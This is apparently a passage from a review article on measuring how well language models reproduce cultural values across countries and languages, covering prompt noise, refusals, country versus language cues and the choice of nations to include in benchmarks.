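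They also compared how widely countries were spread along each axis in the models' answers and in the survey. Claude reproduced only 65% of the survey's spread on the traditional–secular axis and 88% on the survival–self-expression axis, where Qwen reproduced 77%. In the other five cases, the spread did not differ significantly from the survey's. These models can therefore be steered, at least on these questions.

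The result may not carry over to other questions, because the models may have memorised published results from this survey. In Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, which used less familiar questions, recent models reproduced much less of the real spread between societies. Daryani and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions throughout, so their study does not show how much another wording would change the positions.

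### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure that uncertainty. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and built a version of the map from 88 countries with complete data. They gave each model 30 versions of the instructions, combining Tao and colleagues' ten wordings with three tones: a neutral standard tone, a friendly one that invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and a combative one that told it to answer directly and decisively. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation.

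For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

Here σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation across the 30 versions. The signal, σ<sub>culture</sub>, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 is meant to show that the noise is too large to tell the models apart.

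The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for GPT-4o mini. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. The other two studies constructed the map differently, so their units are not the same size.

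Adding the two kinds of noise overstates the problem. If they are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For Qwen2.5-7B on national pride, the noise terms are 0.48 and 0.50 and the signal is 0.70, so the ratio of noise to signal is about 1.4 by addition but 0.99 by the usual method. Recalculating all 117 published pairs this way leaves about 37 with a ratio above 1, or 32% instead of 42%.

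Nguyen and Ahmad defend addition as a conservative upper bound on the noise. An upper bound makes a ratio below 1 more convincing, but the paper's main claim is about ratios above 1, which an upper bound makes easier to reach. Addition also counts some noise twice for the two GPT models. Both ran at their default temperature throughout, so the differences between wordings already include random variation.

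### Why the ratio does not measure adaptability

The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave the same average answer about abortion when the prompt named no country, the signal would be zero and any noise would make the ratio infinite. Yet the same models might give answers that perfectly distinguish Sweden from Jordan when the prompt named the country. Adding a model with unusual answers to the panel would lower the other models' ratios without making any of them more reliable.

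A low ratio can also mislead. A model that gives the same answer to every version of a question has no noise, but its answer may not change in response to a country cue either. Consistency and adaptation therefore need separate tests, and whether more consistent models are also better aligned is an empirical question.

For adaptability, the noise that matters is in the difference between a model's answers for two countries. The table shows the share of people in each country that two hypothetical models predict will agree with a statement.

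| | A, neutral tone | B, neutral tone | Difference | A, friendly tone | B, friendly tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Model Q | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The friendly tone moves each answer by 15 points in both models. In model P, it raises both countries' figures equally, so the difference between them stays the same. In model Q, it removes the difference. A test without a country cue cannot distinguish these cases, and neither Khan and colleagues' format experiments nor Nguyen and Ahmad's study used a country cue.

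A better ratio would divide the standard deviation of the predicted difference between the two populations, across wordings and repeated runs, by the real difference. Tao and colleagues already collected much of the data this requires, since they asked every question in ten wordings for each of 107 countries. But their wordings all had the same neutral tone, so someone would still have to vary the tone and the order of the options.

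### Refusals as missing data

In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride in all 30. The study could not place either model on the map, because a position requires answers to all ten questions.

Statisticians can often ignore answers that are missing at random, but a model's refusals are not random. Safety training makes models cautious about contested subjects, which are often the ones countries differ on most. If a model refuses to answer a question about homosexuality when playing a Jordanian but answers it when playing a Swede, leaving out the question removes a large difference that the benchmark ought to test.

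Refusals can also distort measures of noise. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56, is for AceGPT on abortion, but it is based on five valid answers from ten repeated runs and nine from the 30 versions. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that treating missing answers as perfectly stable would be worse, because a model that always refused would then appear completely reliable.

How researchers handle refusals affects what a score means. Tao and colleagues removed the missing values, which left GPT-3.5 without a position for Libya when the prompt named the country. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again. This fills the gaps, but a model that refuses nine times out of ten can score as well as one that always answers.

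Rewording a survey question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's original wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question had a median noise ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten questions, but the median fell to 0.95 with the original wording.

A benchmark could instead publish the refusal rate for each country and calculate the score twice, once using only the questions a model answered and once treating a refusal as no change between countries. If the ranking of models depends on which score is used, readers should know that.

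### What more careful testing can fix

Random noise is the easiest problem to solve. Suppose the two noise terms are independent, and researchers use *k* wordings with *r* runs of each. The standard error of the average, which measures its uncertainty, is

SE = √(σ<sub>prompt</sub>² / k + σ<sub>seed</sub>² / (k × r))

If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 between wordings and 0.6 between runs of the same wording, 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.60. Ten runs of each of ten wordings give 0.20, and one run of each of 100 wordings gives 0.08. Repeating the same prompt quickly stops helping because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of wording, so researchers gain more by spreading the same number of runs over many wordings.

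Repeated runs are still useful when a model's answers are random. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with human survey answers. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering and Libovický sampled many replies, its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022. When it always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188. Some of the improvement arises because an average of many replies can fall between two answer options. But the gap is large enough to change the conclusion about which population the model resembles, since the largest difference between any two countries in the study was 0.069.

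Libovický recommends dozens of samples and more than one measure of alignment. One measure is not enough. At its best setting, the Mistral model gave average answers close to Americans', but the relationships between its answers to different questions were unlike those in any human population in the study.

Averaging over many prompt wordings does not remove a bias that all the wordings share. The formula assumes that the researchers' wordings are a fair sample of those that matter. If every prompt has a neutral tone and lists the options in the same order, a hundred versions can give a very precise result that would change with a friendly tone or a reversed list. The wordings therefore need to vary in tone, option order and reply format. The same versions should be used for every country, so that shifts common to all of them cancel out when countries are compared.

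Intervals around the scores would show which differences between models are too small to interpret. In Daryani and colleagues' study, Gemini was 0.153 units from the countries' real positions on average and Claude 0.177, but the difference of 0.024 had a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.055, so the data do not establish which model was closer. An interval should also reflect all the choices that could have changed the result. Resampling countries shows how much the result depends on which countries are in the test, but researchers also need to resample the wordings to see how much it depends on wording.

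Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions whose noise ratio is above 1. This would reduce noise but remove a different set of questions for each model. Four of the ten questions would remain for GPT-4o and all ten for Qwen2.5-3B, so their scores would no longer come from the same test. The rule could also remove questions that matter for culture, since the question about abortion had the highest median ratio. A fairer procedure would use a separate group of models to find unstable questions, check that the remaining questions still distinguish the human populations, and give every model under test the same set.

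Khan and colleagues recommend fixing and publishing the design before running the test, as many social scientists do. That would stop researchers from trying several scales and reporting the one with the most striking result. But it would not have shown whether the four-point or five-point scale was the better way to ask GPT-4o about human lives. To find that out, researchers have to plan to use both scales and report any disagreement.

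### From survey answers to advice

None of these measures can establish that a survey score predicts how a model behaves with its users. Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that it does, although people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their own behaviour. For example, a model could reliably report that Jordanians value religion more than Swedes do but still draft the same condolence letter for both.

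The cover-letter experiment was closer to ordinary use, but it had no human ratings from different countries as a standard. To test whether survey scores predict how well models adapt their writing, researchers could give many models a survey and a writing task for the same pairs of countries, and have people from each country judge the writing. If the models that best reproduced the survey differences also adapted their writing best, the cheaper survey could replace the writing task. If not, even a perfectly stable survey score would measure only how well models answer surveys.

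## Whether to signal culture by country or by language

Many tests of language models signal culture by naming a country, but chatbot users may signal it only by writing in their own language. These two cues can lead a model to different answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, the usual colour in English-speaking countries. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. A benchmark with only one of these prompts would record a failure or a success depending on which one it used.

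### The case for each cue

A country cue lets researchers keep everything else in the prompt the same. If the answer changes when "Mexico" replaces "Spain", the change comes from what the model associates with the two countries, not from how well it handles the language or how a translator worded the prompt. Hu and colleagues kept SimBench in English for a similar reason. A country cue can also distinguish between countries that share a language.

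Other researchers signal culture by language because this is closer to how people ordinarily use models. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) argues that most users do not give cues such as nationality, although it offers no count. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that naming a nationality tests what a model knows about a culture rather than which values it expresses by default.

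Naming a country may also encourage stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write short stories many times, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" in the prompt. The country cue made most models' stories more alike, and a language model judge rated them more stereotypical. GPT-4o's stories became only slightly more alike, and the difference could be due to chance.

The same study also tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about local names, cities and customs. Most models scored at least 10 percentage points higher in English with a country cue than in the local language without one. The gap reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a small multilingual model, in Bengali. But these two prompts differ in both language and country cue, so some of the 68 points may be due to weak Bengali skills.

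### Four versions of every prompt

To separate the effects of country and language, researchers can give a model each item in four versions: in English without a country (E), in the local language without a country (L), in the local language with the country (LC), and in English with the country (EC). *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used this design to audit advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table shows the differences between versions that estimate each effect, with the audit's averages across the three models.

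| Difference | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L − E | Effect of language when the prompt names no country | 3.94 − 4.23 = −0.29 |
| LC − EC | Effect of language when the prompt names the country | 3.74 − 3.71 = +0.03 |
| EC − E | Effect of the country cue in English | 3.71 − 4.23 = −0.52 |
| LC − L | Effect of the country cue in the local language | 3.74 − 3.94 = −0.20 |
| LC − E | Effect of both cues together | 3.74 − 4.23 = −0.49 |

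If the two cues worked independently, their combined effect would be −0.81, the sum of −0.29 and −0.52. The actual effect is −0.49. The difference of 0.32 is the interaction, LC − L − EC + E. This means the cues overlap. Once the prompt named the country, switching to the local language made almost no difference on average.

### Opposite effects in Claude and Gemini

The audit used ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to give up a career after marriage because a husband and both families expect it. The country cue was a sentence such as "I am from India". Each model answered every dilemma in three versions for each of nine countries, and once in English with no country named, as a common baseline. Each model therefore gave 28 answers per dilemma, and the audit collected 840 answers in all.

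The next table shows each model's results. The first two columns of figures are Cohen's d, and the last is in points on the five-point scale. Negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

| Model | Language, no country (L − E) | Country, in English (EC − E) | Language, country named (LC − EC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 (p = 0.017) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 (p = 0.097) |
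| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 (p = 0.034) |

When the prompt named the country, the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. These opposite shifts largely cancel out in the average. When the prompt didn't name a country, the local language instead made Gemini's advice more collectivist. A benchmark that reports a language effect for Gemini therefore needs to state whether its prompts named a country.

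The evidence for these opposite effects is weak. They amount to 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and neither would pass a standard correction for testing three models, which requires a p-value below 0.0167. Jeripity Venkata used machine translation and only one wording per dilemma, so a few awkward sentences could have affected the results. The paper also concludes that language has no effect on GPT-5.4, but the model's estimated shift is two thirds the size of Gemini's. The country effect is clearer, although the 95% interval for Claude includes zero.

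The scoring could also have created some of the differences, because the judges' prompt named each user's country. A judge might rate the same advice as more collectivist if the user is labelled as Indian. The Nigerian prompts happen to allow a check, because they were all in English. Without a country cue, their text was the same as the baseline, but the users were labelled as Nigerian instead of American. The average scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so the label seems to have had little effect, at least for Nigeria.

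### Adaptation or a general shift

Even a clear language effect may not be cultural. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked five models to choose a depressed person's symptoms from a list of 14. Clinical studies have found that patients in several Asian countries report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, while Western patients emphasise emotional ones. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of bodily symptoms that a model chose for Americans, Canadians and Australians from the share it chose for Japanese, Chinese and Indian people, and counted a larger positive difference as better alignment.

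With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and prompt showed the expected pattern. Switching the Asian cases to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved alignment in 15 of the 30, as many as expected by chance, and the overall change was not significant (p = 0.90). Only a small DeepSeek model improved significantly, while GPT-4o got worse in all its conditions. Every prompt named the nationality, so the study estimates LC − EC, the effect of language with the country held fixed.

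The study did not ask about Americans in Japanese, so it cannot show that DeepSeek adapted to culture. Let A(l, c) be the share of bodily symptoms that a model chooses in language l for a person from country c. Sakai and colleagues' measure for Japan and the United States combines two effects:

A(Japanese, Japan) − A(English, US) = [A(Japanese, Japan) − A(Japanese, US)] + [A(Japanese, US) − A(English, US)]

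The first bracket is adaptation to the country, and the second is a general effect of writing in Japanese. If a model chose bodily symptoms 40% of the time in English and 50% in Japanese for Japanese and American patients alike, its alignment score would rise by ten points without any adaptation to the country. The four-condition design can't separate the two effects either, unless researchers also name a second country in each language. Kwok and colleagues' results show that this problem occurs in practice. GPT-3.5's differences between countries matched people's when all the answers were in the same language, but not when each country had its own.

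Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, included these missing combinations. They gave 20 American and Chinese models a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable. The prompts were in English or Chinese, and described the model as American, Chinese or neither. They then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of answers and 0 for unrelated ones.

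Prompting a model in a population's language raised the similarity of its survey answers to that population's by 0.042, and giving it that nationality raised it by 0.038. On the moral questionnaire, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014. Combining the cues added little beyond the sum of their separate effects. Both cues helped, but only weakly. Without a stated nationality, the models' survey answers were about 0.30 more similar to Americans' than to Chinese people's.

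Like the audit, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found more overlap between the country and language cues. Naming the country reduced models' total distance from American and Chinese survey answers by 18.7% in English, but by only 4.9% in Chinese. Results from a benchmark that tests country cues in only one language might therefore not hold in another.

### When a changed answer is wrong

Many studies show only that a cue changes a model's answers, and the change can be in the wrong direction. Negru and colleagues asked four models, in English and Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debate site, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". No prompt named a country. The researchers scored the answers on Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture and compared the two languages for each model on each dimension. Only a few of the 24 comparisons were statistically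 significant.

In one significant change, DeepSeek-R1's score for power distance (acceptance of unequal power) fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, although Chinese people score high on this dimension. A test that measured only change would have counted this as adaptation. The study is weaker evidence that the other scores do not depend on language, because some dimensions had few relevant statements (24 for long-term orientation) and no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations.

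Country cues can also make answers worse. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models' answers with human response rates in five countries. Giving a model a persona from the country slightly improved the match for India and the United States, made almost no difference for Brazil, and tended to worsen it for the United Kingdom and South Africa.

Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice in the audit was on average 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers would predict, but this gap between models and people is unreliable. For the two dilemmas about marriage, the audit takes people's values from question 45, which it lists as measuring attitudes to divorce. The survey's divorce question is actually in the block numbered 177 to 195, which Haslett and colleagues used. The audit also puts Japan's average for question 45 at the top of the scale and Nigeria's at the bottom, which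 would require every respondent in each country to have given the same extreme answer. These problems do not affect the differences between the four conditions, which do not depend on the survey.

### Names, wording and cultural content

A model can also seem to adapt to a language because its text contains recognisable names. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations. Software then searched the stories and reports for cultural markers, such as "Monsieur Léon", "Thanksgiving" or "Eight Treasure Duck". Only 6.6% of the stories and reports had usable markers, so the results that follow exclude most of them.

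The researchers trained a classifier to identify the language that each marker came from. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Version of the marker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.991 |
| English translation | 0.721 |
| English translation with names masked | 0.558 |

The first result is unsurprising, since Chinese characters identify a text as Chinese whatever its topic. Translation and masking together removed about two thirds of the accuracy above chance, so much of the apparent cultural signal came from wording and names.

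The remaining third does not measure genuine adaptation. Masking can remove suitable cultural content, such as a character called Grandma Li in a story for Chinese children. The classifier also detects only that a festival or dish differs from those in the other languages, not whether it fits the story. Feng and colleagues do not claim to measure cultural competence, and their three languages all have plenty of training text.

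Jain and Chopra found that more of the cultural signal survives in complete answers. They put 20 requests for advice, none of which mentioned a culture, to five models in six languages. After they translated the answers into English, another language model linked most of them to the culture associated with the original language. But they did not mask names, which may have made some answers easy to recognise. Applying Feng and colleagues' controls to complete answers would show how much of the advice itself had changed.

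### Comprehension as a confound

A language cue also tests how well a model understands and writes the language. Jain and Chopra found that their judge consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than English ones. To check whether the judge was biased, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers were worse in content. A low score for Hindi could therefore reflect poor advice in general rather than a failure to adapt to India.

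*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by varying language and country separately. It asked eight models the same 100 questions about national statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table shows average accuracy in English and Yorùbá.

| | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
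| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yorùbá | 11% | 28% | 27% |

Even in English, accuracy was about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria, so missing knowledge explains most of that gap. But switching to Yorùbá also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on questions about Britain and America, which require no knowledge of Nigeria. The same drop would reduce a model's score on a cultural test in Yorùbá, however well the model adapted to the culture.

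Having to write the answer in Yorùbá seems to explain little of the loss in accuracy. When Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions in Yorùbá but asked for answers in English, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. They go too far in concluding that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact, because the model still had to understand a Yorùbá question, and average accuracy on the same facts was nine points higher in English.

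Researchers can correct for comprehension by adding neutral questions, on which culture should make no difference. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) did this for about 80 models and 13 languages in *The Masked Advantage*. They measured how much worse models did in the local language than in English on neutral questions, and subtracted this gap from the same gap on questions about the local culture. They measured performance in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer.

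For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language lowered models' log-odds of answering correctly by 1.22 on neutral questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones. A model that answers 70% of the cultural questions correctly in English would fall to 41% with the larger drop but only to 64% with the smaller one. It would still do worse in the local language, but by much less than its general weakness in that language would predict. Zhang and colleagues found this relative advantage on cultural questions in 98% of the model-language combinations they report. They infer that local languages give models better access to cultural knowledge.

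The pattern could also arise because the neutral questions were first written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. Each set probably reads more naturally in its original language, and models may have seen the originals in training. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the risk from poor translation but not from memorised questions. A fairer control would include neutral questions first written in Telugu or Nepali.

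### What each cue can support

An English prompt that names a country can show whether a model adapts its answers to that country when language is not a barrier, but not how it responds to someone who writes in Hindi and never mentions India.

A language cue comes closer to that user's experience, but speakers of one language may live in several countries, so a single country's answers may be the wrong standard. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* gives a formula for what an ideal model would do:

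P(y | X) = Σ<sub>B</sub> P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

The model weights the answer suited to each possible background by how likely that background is, given the conversation. If 60% of a service's Spanish-speaking users were Mexican and 40% were Spanish, a benchmark could weight the two countries' answers by those shares. For practical advice, it might be better to ask where the user lives.

Indirect cues in English avoid both the language barrier and an unnatural statement of nationality. When Veselovsky and colleagues put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before each question, most of the gap between the two kinds of prompt disappeared. But models can recognise a cue without adapting their answer to it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, they often identified the user's country and still used the wrong units.

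A model can give different advice when it works in another language than when it answers in English as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models. When the models worked in one of 12 languages other than English, they recommended confrontation 28.8% of the time. When they answered in English as a "native speaker" of the same language, the figure was 32.3%, closer to the 34.1% for ordinary English prompts. Won and Hu did not collect answers from real speakers, so their results do not show which method is closer to what people would recommend.

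### An experiment to settle the choice

A decisive experiment would start by having people in several countries ask a range of models for advice, in their own words and usual language. Other people from the same countries would rate how well the answers suited them. The sample should include countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Spain, and countries where people use several, such as India and Nigeria. The ratings would rank the models, and a benchmark ought to predict that ranking.

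Researchers would then test the same models on fixed items in all four conditions, name at least two countries in each language, and add neutral questions to measure comprehension and correct the scores for it. If scores from English prompts with a country cue predicted the users' ranking as well as scores from local-language prompts did, the benchmark could use English without translation. If local-language scores predicted the ranking better even after the correction, the benchmark would need language cues too. If local-language scores were better predictors only before the correction, the users' ratings would mostly reflect how well each model handles their language, and the benchmark should report language ability separately from adaptability.

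## Which nationalities and languages to include

Whichever cue a benchmark uses, its designers have to choose which countries and languages to test. It is easiest to include every country with survey data, but the list can then contain many similar countries and few from the regions where models do worst.

### What the list has to make possible

The list needs pairs of countries that differ widely, such as Sweden and Jordan, because a model that ignores the country cue looks accurate when two countries barely differ. Similar pairs, such as Sweden and Norway, are also useful because a model that relies on stereotypes may produce false differences between them.

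A benchmark should include more than one country for each major language. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, built questions about Latin American cultures from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Most models did better on some Latin American countries than on others, and better on the culture of Spain than on that of Latin America. A benchmark that used Spain to represent all Spanish speakers would miss both gaps, just as a single Bengali reference would have hidden the differences between Bangladesh and West Bengal in XCR-Bench.

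The text that models learn from also varies between countries that share a language. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller et al., 2026) used web addresses to link pages in two large collections of web text to countries, then estimated how much of each country's text in a given language concerned each of 14 cultural topics. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of topics, Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart in Arabic, and India and the United States were 0.071 apart in English. Two random halves of one country's pages were usually less than 0.002 apart. The topic labels are unreliable (only 22% matched the labels people had agreed on), but the differences stayed above the noise when the researchers simulated such errors.

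Benchmarks should cover multilingual countries in more than one of their languages. For example, a benchmark could cover India in Hindi, Tamil and English, and also cover Nigeria and the United States in English. This would help separate the effects of country and language.

Places with little text online are easy to leave out, but models are most likely to lack knowledge about them. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while many languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Al Ghussin and colleagues linked 1.33 billion documents in English to Britain, but only 546 in Chichewa to Malawi. They could assign a country to only about a quarter of all documents, so both counts are probably too low, but the unassigned documents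 cannot explain such a large gap.

Drawing questions from records of chatbot use would not correct the imbalance. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from 2023. Of these, 76.3% were in English, while English speakers made up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Chatbot use may have broadened since then, but a benchmark based on this collection would contain almost nothing from Arabic speakers.

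Researchers may also need different methods for different places. Pawar and colleagues point out that Estonian has few speakers but Estonia has good internet access, so researchers can collect web pages and recruit people online. In Sudan, they would need to interview people in person.

### Why twenty similar countries are not twenty tests

Neighbouring countries exchange ideas, and countries with a common ancestry inherit similar customs and institutions. Tonga and Tuvalu lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but share traits inherited from a common Polynesian population. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that proximity and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations in measures of wealth and cultural values.

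A benchmark faces the same problem if a model makes similar mistakes in similar countries. Suppose its errors in any two of *n* countries have a correlation of ρ. The model's average error is then only as certain as an average over this many independent countries:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. If the 20 countries instead came from five unrelated regions of four countries each, every region would contribute 4/2.5 = 1.6, for a total of 8. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but researchers could estimate the real one from the models' scores.

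Geographic distance is a poor guide to which countries are similar. Across 43 countries, *The Culture Within* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between geographic distance and distance in survey values. *Joint modelling of national cultures accounting for within and between-country heterogeneity* (2023) placed the United States and New Zealand close together and found that countries with the same primary language tend to share values.

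Countries' values appear to be more closely associated with wealth than with location. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared countries' answers to 40 World Values Survey questions. In the latest wave, similarity in values had a standardised association of 0.59 with similarity in income, 0.35 with geographic proximity and 0.15 with similarity in religion. The figure for proximity was 0.16 in the first wave, so neighbouring countries have become less useful as separate tests. Benchmark designers should therefore vary income and religion as well as region.

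*Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages are not independent, because they can resemble each other through common descent or contact. Linguists call this Galton's problem. Good results in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in Thai.

### What existing datasets cover

Pawar and colleagues mapped the countries covered in work published up to 2024. Most studies covered rich Western countries, East Asia, Indonesia or India, and few covered Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe or Central Asia. Many studies of Arabic treated the "Arab world" as one culture, so research may cover a language often but still represent its countries poorly.

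Al Ghussin and colleagues more recently examined 277 cultural benchmarks, dividing the world into 19 regions and culture into the same 14 topics. Of the 266 combinations of region and topic, 56 had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 topics, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6. All 56 combinations had at least 50 relevant web documents, so some text exists for each, though a model might not learn much from it. Plentiful text does not guarantee a benchmark either, since 8 of the 14 topics had none specific to British English.

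Counting languages can overstate how broad coverage is. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 multilingual benchmarks, most of which test general language abilities. Together they cover 219 languages, but at least 48 appear in only one dataset. The ten highest-resource languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three.

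Much of this breadth comes from translation. Counting each language in each dataset separately, 56% of the material is translated from English and 36% is original text in the language. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original text, largely because researchers built datasets specifically for African languages. Broad collections tend to have less local content, so combining breadth with local content requires funding local work in every country added. SimBench has a different imbalance, since five English-speaking countries supply over a quarter of its data.

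### How evenly models simulate 59 countries

Including many countries helps only if the results show which of them a model handles badly. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure for this called representational equality, the degree to which a model simulates different populations equally well. It does not require the populations to give similar answers.

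Their human data came from 160 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all 59 countries between 2017 and 2022. They divided each country into groups by two of four attributes (gender, age, education and income), such as women aged 18 to 24. This produced 2,420 groups, each with more than ten respondents. Nine open models from the Llama, Mistral, GLM and Qwen families answered as a member of each group. Each model's probabilities for the answer letters served as its predicted response distribution.

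Jian and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. If p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the real and predicted shares for answer *i*, and m<sub>i</sub> is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>)

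Like total variation distance, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. But a ten-point error increases it more when nearly everyone gives the same answer than when people are evenly divided.

When asked in a survey how much they trust their family, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say "completely", but GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both. If all other answers count as one option and the Iraqi figure is taken as 95%, the same prediction has an accuracy of 0.97 for the United States but only 0.72 for Iraq.

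A country's accuracy is an average over its groups, with equal weight for each of 11 topics. The researchers measure inequality between countries with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the countries' accuracies divided by their mean. If a model scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65 in three countries, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is √((0.10² + 0.05² + 0.15²)/3) = 0.108. The coefficient is then 0.108/0.80, or about 0.135. A lower coefficient means more equal accuracy, but a model that did equally badly in every country would also get the best possible score, 0.

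Among the nine models, GLM-4-9B had the highest mean accuracy, 0.739, and Qwen2.5-3B the lowest, 0.538. The coefficient ranged from 0.029 for ChatGLM3-6B to 0.055 for Qwen2.5-72B. Jian and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are not necessarily more equal. ChatGLM3-6B ranks first on their combined score, although its mean accuracy was only 0.675.

That ranking is questionable because the coefficient depends on whether researchers count accuracy or error. In the three-country example, the errors are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. The standard deviation is still 0.108, but the mean falls to 0.20, so the coefficient rises from 0.135 to 0.54. Recalculating the published results from errors makes GLM-4-9B the most unequal of the nine models and Qwen2.5-7B the most equal. Yet the published gaps imply that GLM-4-9B scored about 0.66 in its worst country, compared with about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B,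 so choosing ChatGLM3-6B because it is more equal would give the worst-served country a poorer match.

### The link with wealth

Models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use, capacity for innovation and quality of government, probably because richer countries produce more text for models to learn from.

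The models' default answers could also explain it. On more than half of the questions, GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis'. Since rich countries tend to share values, a model that drifts towards American answers would do well on Canada or Australia even if it had learned little about either.

Claessens and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated variables that both clustered strongly by location, and ordinary regressions showed a significant link up to 77% of the time. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries, and half were compatible with no association once they accounted for proximity and shared ancestry. Jian and colleagues' correlations do not include such controls, so models may well favour rich countries for reasons other than wealth.

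Their list of 59 countries also has large gaps. India is missing, and the only sub-Saharan African countries are Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not measure the abilities of current models.

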